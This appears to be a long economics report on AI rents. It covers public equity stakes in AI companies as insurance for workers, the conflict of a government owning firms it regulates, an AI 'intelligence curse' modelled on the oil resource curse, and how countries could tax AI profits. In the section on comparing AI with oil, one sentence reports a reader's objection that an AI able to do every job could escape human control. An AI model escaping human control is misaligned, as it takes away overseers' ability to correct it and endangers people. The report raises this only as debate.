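Korinek and Lockwood make a better case for public shares by treating them as insurance. Most people depend on wages. If AI replaces a lot of human work, wages may fall just as AI companies become extremely profitable. Shares in those companies would then pay most when workers needed the money most.

The table compares two funds across three equally likely futures. One fund owns half of the AI industry, while the other owns a mixture of assets, as Norway's fund does, and pays out the same amount on average.

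| Future | Wages | Wages plus AI fund | Wages plus diversified fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces much human work | 50 | 100 | 74 |
| AI progresses slowly | 100 | 105 | 117 |
| AI shares crash and cause a recession | 90 | 90 | 104 |

Workers' income varies between 90 and 105 with the AI fund, and between 74 and 117 with the diversified fund. A worker without AI shares is already exposed to one large risk, so the usual advice to diversify isn't enough to choose between the funds. Norway avoids investing in oil companies at home because the country depends on a high oil price. American workers may be in the opposite position, since AI's success could harm them.

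The AI fund would not help them in the third future. It would also pay them little if AI replaced workers but competition kept developers' profits low. Customers would then get most of the gain through lower prices, and any remaining rent might go to landowners or to foreign chipmakers such as TSMC and SK Hynix. The fund would insure them better if it held shares in many parts of the supply chain. Sanders's bill partly does this by including American chipmakers.

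A tax on profits would provide much of the same insurance, because it would also bring in more when AI companies do well. Shares have two advantages. They give their owner a claim on a company's profits wherever in the world it reports them, and their price goes up before the profits arrive. Jackson and Kanik found that monopoly profits might come too late to help the first workers to lose out. A fund could help those workers sooner by selling some of its shares, but Sanders's fund would have to keep its shares.

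### A regulator that owns what it regulates

In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy quotes the main objection, from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. DeHaven argues that the federal government couldn't stay neutral if it owned AI companies, because it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. He adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds with money from resources they already owned or controlled.

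Even without shares, a government has some interest in companies' profits because it taxes them. If it blocked a model that would have earned 100 in profit, it would lose 21 in company tax. With a 5 per cent stake, as in OpenAI's plan, it would lose about 25 in total, and with a 50 per cent stake, as in Sanders's, about 60. OpenAI's plan would therefore add little to the government's existing conflict of interest, whereas Sanders's would almost triple it.

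The US government already profits from one of its own regulatory decisions. In August 2025 the Trump administration lifted export controls on some less powerful chips in return for 15 per cent of the revenue that Nvidia and AMD earned by selling them to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *List*. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* compares the arrangement to a shareholding because the government gains when sales rise. The government would collect $1.5 billion on sales of $10 billion, but nothing if officials barred the sales as a threat to national security.

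The same pressure could affect decisions about the safety of new models. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that a stake would give the government a vested interest when deciding whether to limit an OpenAI release. The report of the 5 per cent offer came days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. The timing may have been a coincidence, as the two sides had been talking for over a year, but a system that lets companies offer shares to their regulator will always raise the suspicion that the shares are meant to influence its decisions.

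Sanders sees public ownership as a way to make AI safer. He wants the public to be able to slow it down, and directors who answer to a commission could vote against a reckless release. A fund that owned half of every developer would also have less at stake in which of them won the race. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave. The rule is meant to prevent price-fixing, which would benefit a common owner. It might also stop the commission from asking OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down together, which would do much more good than slowing only one of them.

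Governments can also use their power as regulators to acquire the shares. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board papers from Intel, which gave the government 9.9 per cent of its shares in 2025. A government lawyer had warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and its finance chief was told that "rejection will have consequences". The government's leverage came from grants that Congress had intended to give without taking shares. This was a very pure case of the hold-up problem, because Intel had planned its factories around those grants.

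This power will eventually pass to another administration. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressives are considering how to use the government's stakes after the 2028 election. Fortune (2026) reported in August that market strategists expected more scrutiny of the stakes from Congress and the courts, which could hurt the companies' share prices.

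### Non-voting, bought and gradual shares

Shares without votes would keep politicians out of the boardroom. The public would receive the same dividends, and the government could still control dangerous models through ordinary law, which applies whether or not the fund owns shares. Private shareholders would make all the decisions, so the fund would need protection against their paying themselves in ways other than dividends, such as very high salaries. The government would still have a financial interest in the companies it regulates. Without votes, the shares would also fail to serve half of Sanders's purpose, because he wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no".

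The government could also buy the shares at the market price, which would take nothing from anyone and would not deter investors. But the public would then earn only a normal return, like the buyer of Ricardo's best plot, so the shares would provide insurance but no redistribution.

Buying would also put public money at risk. If the government borrowed $7 trillion at 4 per cent to buy half of the industry, it would owe $280 billion a year in interest. A payout of $350 billion would leave $70 billion after interest, or about $200 a person. If the shares lost half their value, the government would still owe the full $7 trillion.

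Smaller purchases can do well. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, valued the Intel stake at $42 billion in July 2026, more than the government had spent on all 30 deals it had made by then. But one lucky or forced bargain isn't much evidence about what the government would earn by paying full price. A fairer version of the Intel deal would settle the terms beforehand, with the company agreeing to give the government shares when it accepts a grant, public land or a grid connection.

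A gradual levy, as in Altman's 2021 plan, would be less of a shock. At 2 per cent a year, the public would own about 18 per cent of a company after ten years. Because investors would anticipate the later transfers, the share price would drop by about a fifth on the day of the announcement, on the assumptions in the first row of the valuation table. New projects would have to earn roughly two percentage points more a year, which would discourage some investment, but far less than a rule that takes half of every new share issue.

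A fund could combine these changes by holding non-voting shares, building up its stake at 1 or 2 per cent a year and being free to sell. It would keep most of the insurance and create a much smaller conflict of interest. It would also need to contribute its part when companies raised new money, or the levy would still fall partly on normal returns. Such a fund would be small for many years. If AI replaced most work by 2030, a levy of 2 per cent a year that began in 2027 would have given the public only about 6 per cent of the industry by then.

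## Could living off AI rents produce a resource curse?

If taxes or dividends from AI paid for most of a government's spending, the government would need little money from its citizens. Several oil producers have been in that position for decades, and many of them have grown slowly, fought civil wars or remained dictatorships. Economists and political scientists call this pattern the resource curse, though they disagree about how common it is and whether the resources cause it.

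### How easy money can do harm

One explanation is Dutch disease, named after the Netherlands, where manufacturers struggled after the discovery of a large gas field. Suppose a factory exports tables for $100 each and spends 90 crowns making each one. When a crown is worth $1, the factory earns 10 crowns a table. Then an oil boom brings in foreign money and pushes the crown up to $1.25. The table still sells for $100, but that is now worth 80 crowns, so the factory loses 10 crowns on every table.

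People also spend some of the oil money on things that only local workers can supply, such as houses and restaurant meals, which draws workers out of the factories. *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (Sachs and Warner, 1997) explains that this slows growth only if manufacturing is special in some way. Perhaps factories teach skills that people don't learn elsewhere, though Sachs and Warner accept that there is little evidence for this. Or perhaps education pays off only in manufacturing. If so, young people who expect to work elsewhere skip it, the next generation has worse teachers, and the country stays unskilled.

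An AI boom could raise the value of a country's currency, as an oil boom can. Losing other factories might matter less in an AI boom, because making chips also teaches workers skills. But if AI removed the reward for education, the country could still lose skills, whatever happened to its exchange rate.

Resource revenue is also unstable. *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies* (Chirkova, 2017) cites an estimate that a fall in the oil price from $150 to $50 a barrel would halve Nigeria's GDP. Governments tend to raise public salaries and pensions during a boom, then can't afford them when it ends. AI revenue may be no steadier, judging by the swings in rental prices for H100 GPUs.

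Rents can also tempt people to fight over income instead of producing it. *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) models a country whose entrepreneurs can run businesses or grab a share of the rent through lobbying, bribery or theft. Suppose there are 100 entrepreneurs, and each business makes a profit of 2, plus 0.02 for every business in the country, because businesses create customers for one another. If all 100 run businesses, each makes 4 and total profit is 400.

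Now the country finds oil that yields a rent of 150, and only grabbers get any of it. Fifty entrepreneurs give up their businesses to become grabbers and get 3 each. The 50 remaining businesses also make 3 each, because they have fewer customers. Total income is 300, so the oil has made the country poorer by 100. If the law had given every entrepreneur an equal share of the rent, nobody would have switched and the total would have been 550.

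Most countries are somewhere in between. In the model, nobody switches as long as a producer's share of the rent, as a fraction of a grabber's share, is at least:

Rent / (rent + total business profits)

With business profits of 400, the fraction is 27 per cent for a rent of 150 and 75 per cent for a rent of 1,200. A country where producers get half as much of the rent as grabbers would be safe from the resource curse with the smaller rent but not with the larger one. So if AI rents turned out to be far bigger than oil rents, institutions that were good enough to prevent a curse from oil might not prevent one from AI.

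The last mechanism concerns rulers who don't need taxpayers. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a "rentier state", one that lives on payments from abroad. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* recounts his observation that such a government could expand without taxing its citizens, and could use the money to buy off some opponents and repress others. Later writers reversed the American colonists' slogan to "no representation without taxation".

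### Does resource wealth slow growth?

Sachs and Warner made the curse famous with a 1995 paper, which they updated in 1997. They compared countries' growth between 1970 and 1990 with their exports of farm products, minerals and fuels as a share of GDP in 1970. Where that share was 16 percentage points higher, growth was 1.51 points a year lower, enough to leave a country about a quarter poorer after 20 years. With other controls, the difference was as small as 0.62 points.

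But this share measures how much a country depends on its resources rather than how much it has. Suppose two countries each export oil worth 10. One has a GDP of 100 and the other, after a civil war has destroyed its factories, has a GDP of 20. The shares are 10 and 50 per cent, so the poorer country looks five times as rich in oil. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes work by Brunnschweiler and Bulte, who found that countries with more resources grew faster. They think conflict and bad institutions cause the dependence.

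Mehlum and colleagues reused Sachs and Warner's data for 87 countries but let the effect vary with an index of institutional quality. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines ratings of corruption, bureaucracy, the rule of law, and the risk that the government will seize property or break contracts. The table uses their estimates to show the effect of having a resource share that is 10 percentage points higher.

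| Institutional quality | Effect on yearly growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 |
| 0.93 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.1 |

Only 15 of the 87 countries scored above 0.93, including Norway, Canada, Australia and the United States. The result is less secure than it looks in the table, because the role of institutions was no longer statistically significant at the usual level when Mehlum and colleagues left out the African countries. Growth may also improve institutions, although they cite later work that found a similar pattern after trying to allow for this.

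### Does it keep dictators in power?

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. A country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait scored 1.5 points lower because of its oil. The harm was mostly in poor countries. In Ross's model, finding an oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

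Comparing countries can mislead, because Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. One remedy is to check whether each country becomes less democratic as its own oil income grows. Ross mentions in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer significant when he did this. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made the same kind of comparison with records going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for resources to harm democracy.

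Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries provide little evidence about oil states. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept most of the rent. Then governments nationalised the fields or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries, but after 1980 they did so at less than half the rate of other countries. On this account, oil began to help dictators stay in power once their governments received more of the rent.

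Smith and Waldner still doubt that there is a general curse. They find it almost entirely among the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and argue that even there the data are biased, because the small oil states that survived are not a fair sample. Elsewhere the record is mixed. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, and both Mexico and Indonesia did so after long dictatorships. In some regions, oil may have helped new democracies last. Treisman's *Oil and Democracy in Russia* (2010) found that even a large rise in mineral income hardly changes the politics of a country with an established oil industry.

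The evidence that oil helps existing dictatorships survive is stronger than the evidence that it destroys democracies. That would make AI rents more worrying in an autocracy than in the United States or South Korea. But the studies all cover a period when rich countries needed educated workers, and AI could change that.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could harm every country the way oil harmed the worst-governed ones. Companies would first hire fewer junior staff. In one of their examples, an AI system does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. Better systems would then replace more senior people, and any company that kept its staff would lose business to competitors that didn't.

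If governments and companies earned their money from AI, chips, land and energy, they would have less reason to invest in people. Suppose a state spends $100,000 on educating a child, and the education raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000 in today's money. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the state gets back $150,000. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $100,000, the state gets back only $30,000, and a government that cared only about revenue would stop paying for the education.

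Governments also spend money on people because people can vote them out or overthrow them. *The Intelligence Curse* illustrates this with Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 a person. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child deaths from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while Equatorial Guinea cut them only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to threats of revolt, which gave Oman's ruler a reason to share the money.

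Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in three ways. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, whereas AI and robots might do both. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving. And a government with automated surveillance and drones would have less to fear from a revolt. If it no longer needed soldiers, it would also be free of the group that most often overthrows rulers.

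They propose to "avert, diffuse and democratize". Averting means building better defences against AI catastrophes, so that governments have less reason to put all AI under central control. Diffusing means building AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and eventually giving everyone an AI that serves their own interests. Democratizing means tying institutions more closely to ordinary people before the incentives change.

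Diffusion, or spreading AI tools that help workers, is the AI version of an oil state developing other industries. A company that can replace ten analysts for $100,000 a year has no reason to buy a tool that merely helps them, just as an oil company has no reason to start a textile industry. Governments would have to subsidise tools that help workers or tax AI that replaces them, and keep doing so as replacing workers became cheaper.

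### Is the comparison with oil right?

In online debate about the essays, readers objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, two of the main examples, differ in too many ways to prove that institutions caused their different outcomes. The essayists replied with historical studies of how a state's income shapes it. In nineteenth-century Peru, the government sold guano (bird droppings used as fertiliser), abolished taxes, borrowed heavily and never modernised its tax system. Peru shows how resource income can keep a state from developing its tax system, but one case can't establish how often this happens.

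Another reader argued that an AI able to do every job could also build weapons or escape human control, which would make unemployment a minor worry. The authors answered that people might keep control of AI and still lose their place in the economy. Another objection was that coups, propaganda and lobbying would threaten democracy sooner than slow changes in economic incentives. The authors replied that coups and lobbying become easier as the economy needs people less.

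Lobbying deserves more weight, because AI money goes to private companies before it reaches a government. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil protected dictators only once states took the rent from foreign companies. The United States is still at the earlier stage, before the state takes the rent. Nvidia's ordinary taxes come to roughly $49 billion a year, which would be only about 1 per cent of federal revenue even if it all went to the federal government. Oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. To match Norway's share, Washington would have to collect more than $1.5 trillion a year from AI.

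The more revenue a government raises from AI, through taxes or shares, the more its finances resemble those of an oil state. But if it doesn't collect the rent, the companies keep the money and can use it to influence politics. Smith and Waldner describe a study of American states by Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe which suggests that private ownership offers only limited protection against the resource curse. States with more oil and coal had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor, even though private companies owned the resources.

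Existing institutions are the best reason to doubt the pessimistic forecast. *The Intelligence Curse* itself cites research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's, so a government that closed the schools would lose the next election.

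We don't know whether democracy would last once people had no economic power to defend it with. Strikes would achieve nothing if AI could do the strikers' work, nor would a tax revolt if nobody paid much tax. No oil democracy has tested this. In Norway, for example, people still had jobs and could still go on strike.

### Keeping the government answerable

Some of the most relevant evidence on AI dividends comes from Brazil, where elections were not enough to make local officials spend oil money well. The oil company Petrobras has to share 3 per cent of its revenue with municipalities, in amounts that depend largely on where the oil and pipelines are. This money makes up as much as 30 per cent of a municipality's budget. Chirkova reports that Caselli and Michaels found it led to larger homes for municipal employees but not for other residents. Reports of corruption also became more common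 in places with a lot of oil.

It is less clear that the absence of taxes was to blame. Ross found that countries which raise more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales are more democratic, and that allowing for this reduces the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. But the link almost disappeared when he looked at taxes two or three years earlier. His measure also combines company taxes with taxes on wages, so we can't use it to judge whether a state that taxed a few AI companies would be as answerable as one that taxed millions of workers.

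A government could try to restore the link by paying its AI revenue to citizens and then taxing some of it back. Suppose it receives 100 in dividends and needs 60 for public services. It can keep the 60 and pay out 40, or pay out all 100 and collect 60 in tax. Citizens end up with 40 either way, but in the second case they can see what the services cost, and they have more reason to object if the services are worth only 50.

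Paying AI rents directly to citizens works much better while they have other income. Someone who earns $40,000 and gets a $1,000 payment can risk angering the government, but someone who lives entirely on a $20,000 payment can't. Alaska's dividend would offer such a person little security, because legislators set it every year. If citizens instead held shares in their own names, and courts protected those shares like any other property, officials couldn't easily cut off the income.

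Spending rules can protect public budgets from volatile revenue. Suppose AI revenue over four years is 100, 200, 30 and 70. A government that spends it as it arrives has to cut spending by 85 per cent in the third year, while one that saves in good years can spend 100 every year. If it keeps its savings abroad, as Norway does, it also avoids pushing up its own currency. But a government with large savings can go for years without relying on taxpayers, so a rule that steadies spending could also make the government more independent of its citizens.

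Keeping several sources of revenue helps with both problems. If AI revenue halves, a government that relies on AI for 30 per cent of its revenue loses 15 per cent of the total, while one that relies on it for 75 per cent loses 37.5 per cent.

| Measure | Other exporters | Unstable revenue | Fights over the rent | Need for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the money abroad | Protects them | Smooths it | Helps only if politicians can't raid the fund | May reduce it |
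| Equal payments to citizens | Little help, because people spend much of it at home | Passes the swings on to households | Leaves officials less to fight over | Little change unless the state taxes some back |
| Keeping taxes on wages and spending | Little help | Steadies the total | Little help | Preserves it while people have their own income |

If labour's share of income falls towards zero, as it does in Restrepo's model, wage taxes will raise very little. A sales tax would still raise money, but if people's only income came from the state, the tax would only take back part of what the state had paid out. A democracy therefore has good reason to settle who owns the AI income while most people still earn wages and have the bargaining power that comes with them.

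### Taiwan and South Korea

The first economies to live partly off AI rents may be Taiwan and South Korea, which Sachs and Warner named among the star performers that had grown rich without natural resources. Companies in both now profit from a shortage of chips. At the rate they earned in the third quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix would make about $250 billion in operating profit in a year, and Taiwan's TSMC about $108 billion. Each sum is more than a tenth of the home economy's 2025 GDP.

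South Korea also shows how quickly a government could come to depend on one company. If SK Hynix paid tax at 25 per cent on those profits, it would owe about $63 billion a year. South Korea's national taxes raised roughly $260 billion in 2025, so a single company could soon provide nearly a fifth of the total. The real figure would be lower if the company deducted the cost of new factories or if memory prices fell, as they have done sharply many times before.

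This dependence isn't yet a curse. Both countries are democracies, and a chip factory needs thousands of engineers, so their governments still have strong reasons to pay for schools and universities. Memory and chip manufacturing also reward learning by doing, unlike oil wells. The risk most similar to an oil boom is that South Korea will commit to permanent spending because of a few extraordinary years.

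Dutch disease would appear as a rising currency, with exporters of cars, ships and machinery losing sales abroad while chip exports grew. The clearest sign would be carmakers losing engineers to chip companies because they could no longer match the pay. A rise in the won or the Taiwan dollar wouldn't by itself prove Dutch disease, because currencies move for many reasons. A fall in car exports wouldn't prove it either if the cause was a new American tariff or competition from China.

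## Which countries could collect AI rents?

South Korea and Taiwan can tax AI profits because they have the chip factories. Most countries have neither chip factories nor a frontier developer, only people and businesses that pay for AI. How much of the rent these countries could collect depends on tax treaties, what customers could use instead, and how the United States responds.

### Which governments tax the profits now

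Governments mostly tax a company's profit where it has its factories, staff and patents, not where its customers live. The table applies each country's ordinary tax rate to the third-quarter operating profit of its largest AI supplier.

| Country | Company | Operating profit ($bn) | Ordinary rate | Tax at that rate ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia | 77.5 | 21% | 16.3 |
| South Korea | SK Hynix | 62.8 | about 25% | 15.7 |
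| Taiwan | TSMC | about 27 | 20% | 5.4 |

Nvidia's actual tax bill was probably nearer $12 billion, partly because the US charges only about 14 per cent on much of what American companies earn from foreign customers through patents and designs held in the US. The Netherlands also taxes profits from a company's own research at 9 per cent instead of its ordinary 25.8 per cent, which helps ASML. Garicano and Saa-Requejo add Japan and Germany to the list of countries that supply chip production.

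Chipmakers can't move an existing factory, but they can choose where to build the next one, as TSMC has done in Arizona. A company can transfer the rights to a chip design or a model to another country in an afternoon. Ireland has attracted many such rights with low taxes. It collected about €28 billion in corporate tax in 2024, excluding back taxes from Apple, and ten companies paid more than half of it.

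### How a model's profit moves abroad

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed base there, such as an office or a factory. A developer can serve German customers from a data centre in Texas without a base in Germany. It can also choose which of its subsidiaries owns the model. Irwin and colleagues describe moving ownership of such assets to low-tax countries as a standard way for digital companies to avoid tax.

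Suppose a Californian developer has a subsidiary in a country that taxes profits at 5 per cent.

1. Before the developer finishes a new model, the subsidiary buys the right to sell it outside the US. There is a one in ten chance that this right will be worth 300, so the subsidiary pays 30.
2. The model succeeds. A German customer pays the subsidiary 100, of which 40 goes to a cloud company for running the model.
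3. A sales office in Germany spends 5 on staff, and the subsidiary pays it 5.4. Germany can tax the 0.4.
4. The other 54.6 is profit in the low-tax country, which collects 2.7.

Tax offices require the subsidiary to pay what an unrelated buyer would have paid. But nobody sells unfinished frontier models, and only the developer knows how promising this one was. If the true chance of success was one in two, a fair price would have been 150, and the developer has moved 120 of value out of the US untaxed.

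The group can save more tax through loans between its own companies. If the subsidiary lends money to a sister company in Germany, each 10 of interest reduces German tax by about 3 and adds 0.5 of tax in the low-tax country.

If the parent company had kept the rights to the model, the US could have collected up to 11.5 in tax on the 54.6. Germany would still have taxed only the 0.4. Stopping this kind of profit shifting would therefore mainly help the US Treasury. A country that has only the company's customers needs a different rule to collect a share of the rents.

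### The OECD's two pillars

In 2021 most of the world's governments agreed on such a rule as part of a two-part deal negotiated through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. "Pillar One" would let customers' countries tax a quarter of the largest companies' profits above 10 per cent of revenue. The 10 per cent is a crude allowance for a normal return, so the tax would fall on something close to rent. On Nvidia's latest quarter, the first $11.6 billion of profit would be exempt, and customers' countries could tax a quarter of the remaining $65.9 billion, or $16.5 billion. At a rate of 25 per cent, those countries would collect $4.1 billion. They would collect nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic until those companies made large profits.

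Pillar One never took effect. It needed a treaty that included the US, and President Trump rejected the deal in January 2025. Several countries had promised to drop their own digital taxes once Pillar One began, and the US had paused its tariff threats in return, but that agreement has lapsed, according to the Tax Foundation (2026).

Pillar Two is a 15 per cent minimum tax that many countries have adopted. In the example, the subsidiary pays 5 per cent on 54.6, so it owes about 5.5 more. The low-tax country has the first chance to collect this. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't either, the other countries where the group operates can.

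In January 2026 governments agreed to let groups with a US parent opt out of the last two steps for financial years starting in 2026 or later (Baker McKenzie 2026). The low-tax country can still collect its own top-up, as the accounting firm Grant Thornton points out, and the US has a separate minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, call the arrangement flawed but prefer it to abandoning the minimum tax.

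The deal puts a lower limit on the tax American AI companies pay but doesn't give their customers' countries more of it. Germany can no longer collect the 5.5, even as a last resort.

### What oil importers take at the pump

Countries that import oil can tax petrol even though they can't tax the wells it comes from. OPEC, the exporters' group, has long complained that rich importing countries earn more from taxing oil products than its members earn from selling the crude. Britain taxes both oil production and fuel. Its fuel duty raises roughly £24 billion a year, about nine times what the OBR expected from taxes on oil and gas production in 2025–26.

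Some of that money may come out of the oil producers' rent. The barrel that costs $25 to bring to market and sells for $70 earns a rent of $45. If producers would pump the same amount at any price above $25, a $30 duty in every importing country would leave the price drivers pay at $70, because a higher price would leave some oil unsold. Producers would then receive $40 a barrel, and importing countries would collect $30 of the rent.

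If one small country imposes the duty alone, tankers go elsewhere until its drivers pay about $100, so the country is taxing its own citizens. For a small duty in a competitive world market, the part that producers bear is:

Producers' share = m × d / (d + s)

Here, m is the country's share of world consumption. If the price rises by 1 per cent, buyers cut their purchases by d per cent and producers pump s per cent more. If d is 0.5 and s is 0.1, producers bear 83 per cent of a worldwide duty, 17 per cent of a duty in countries that use a fifth of the oil, and less than 1 per cent in a country that uses a hundredth. Producers can also push the price back up by agreeing to pump less, as OPEC does.

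The British duty is therefore mostly a tax on British drivers, which may still be justified by the cost of roads and pollution.

A small country may do better taxing AI than taxing oil. An oil producer that sells a barrel to Portugal can't sell the same barrel to Germany, but an AI developer with spare computing power can serve both. If a job costs $2 to run and sells for $6, the developer gains by selling it as long as Portugal takes less than $4 in tax. When computing power is scarce, AI is more like oil, because the developer can use the same chips to serve customers in an untaxed country. Portuguese customers then have to pay the tax themselves or use a worse model.

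### Digital services taxes and charges on AI

The design of the charge also affects who pays. In the earlier example, the frontier model can sell for $6 because the best open-weight model costs $1. The table compares three charges that each raise about 55 cents on a frontier job. Prices include the charge, and the last two columns show how the 55 cents is split.

| Charge | Open-weight price | Frontier price | Customer pays | Developer pays |
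|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 cents on every job | $1.55 | $6.55 | $0.55 | $0 |
| 10 per cent on every sale | $1.10 | $6.10 | $0.10 | $0.45 |
| 10 per cent on large companies' sales only | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0 | $0.55 |

As with the token tax, the developer can raise its price only by as much as the charge raises the price of the alternative. A digital services tax resembles the last row, because only large companies owe it, as a percentage of their revenue. But if a large cloud company also sells the open-weight model, the price of that model rises too, and customers pay some of the tax.

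Economists haven't settled who pays existing digital taxes, according to EconoFact's *The US*. The Tax Foundation, which opposes these taxes, thinks they work much like duties on petrol or cigarettes.

Britain has charged 2 per cent since 2020 on the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users. France charges 3 per cent. *Les géants du numérique ne seront pas davantage taxés* (Musset, 2026) reports that French deputies rejected an increase to 15 per cent in October 2026, which would have raised about €4 billion more a year. Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria together collected an estimated $3.6 billion from such taxes in 2025 (*2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes*, by the American industry lobby CCIA, 2026), which is how much operating profit Nvidia makes in about four days.

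The European Union may adopt its own version. In November, European Council President António Costa proposed a 3 per cent levy to help fund the EU's 2028–2034 budget, according to Euronews' *EU budget* (2026). EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026) reports that opponents estimate it would raise about €35 billion over the seven years. The levy would cover advertising, online marketplaces and the sale of user data. It would therefore apply to a chatbot's advertising revenue but not to subscriptions or companies' payments for tokens, which make up most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

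Extending it to AI wouldn't raise much yet. If EU customers accounted for a fifth of the two companies' $108 billion in annualised sales, 3 per cent would come to about $650 million.

A charge on data would raise even less from AI. French deputies voted in October for a tax per gigabyte on companies that send large amounts of data, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Les députés votent une taxe sur les gigaoctets*. A gigabyte holds about an hour of video or 250 million tokens of text. At $25 per million tokens, that text would sell for about $6,000. A charge that video companies could afford would therefore hardly affect an AI developer.

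Every member state must agree to the EU levy. Kitson's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (2026) reports that Spain, Denmark, Italy and France support national digital taxes, while Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Malta are reluctant. Ireland and the Netherlands benefit from the present rules, and Ireland also has reason to fear retaliation. Its main business lobby warned the prime minister of a "severe risk" of provoking Trump, according to The Irish Times' *‘Severe risk’ proposed EU digital tax provokes Trump, business lobby warns Martin* (2026).

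In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax (Binkley, 2026). The EU sells the US more than €500 billion of goods a year. If such a tariff cost Europe even €50 billion a year, a one in ten chance of it would cancel out the €5 billion a year from the levy. The threat may be a bluff, since Britain and France still had their taxes months later. Fuel duties never faced this kind of threat, because oil exporters needed their customers at least as much as their customers needed them.

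### America's cut of chip sales to China

The US government has claimed a share of AI revenue from foreign customers. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 per cent of Chinese sales in exchange for export licences for two chips, the H20 and the MI308. For the more powerful H200, Trump first asked for 50 per cent and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, offered 15. They settled on 25, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026).

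The first deal had a weak legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a separate law bars the Commerce Department's export-control bureau from charging for export licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The second deal avoided an export tax by sending H200 chips to China through the US, where the government could charge a 25 per cent import tariff. The tariff is easier to defend because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that the president may charge licence fees on imports for national security reasons (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

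Neither deal seems to have raised much. Nvidia's top lawyer told Congress he had informed the administration that the company would not pay the 15 per cent, because he saw no legal basis for it (News Made Clear, *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales*, 2026). In July 2026, a US official said only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). China then let in a limited number under its own import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In November, Nvidia said it would stop selling the chip there (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). If each H200 sold for $30,000, the tariff on 10,000 of them would be $75 million.

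Like an oil royalty, the charge is a share of revenue, whatever the seller's costs. For every $100 of sales, a 25 per cent charge would leave Nvidia with $42 of its $67 profit, but a chipmaker with a profit of $20 would lose $5 and stop selling. Even Nvidia would have reason to stop making these sales if it could use the same factory capacity for an American customer, because it would pay no charge on that sale.

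The US and China are also like an oil exporter and an importer. The US can block chip exports, and China can block imports while its own companies learn to make chips. If either government blocks sales, the 25 per cent charge raises no revenue.

### Countries with neither chips nor developers

Such a country can raise money most quickly by taxing AI use, and an ordinary value-added tax can do this. A tax on every sale takes almost as much from the frontier developer as a tax on large companies alone, and the US would find it harder to call the tax discriminatory because domestic sellers pay it too. But businesses can reclaim the value-added tax they pay, so it captures rent only on what consumers buy.

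Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that "middle powers", such as European countries, form a coalition and pool money and talent to build an open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier. This would raise no revenue, but it would limit what frontier developers could charge. They think such a model is affordable because private investors in China put $12.4 billion into AI in 2025, less than a twentieth of the American figure.

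In the earlier example of a job worth $50, the only frontier model succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The most its developer can charge depends on how good the $1 open-weight model is.

| Best open-weight model | Most the frontier developer can charge |
|---|---|
| Succeeds 80 per cent of the time | $6 |
| Succeeds 70 per cent of the time | $11 |
| None | $45 |

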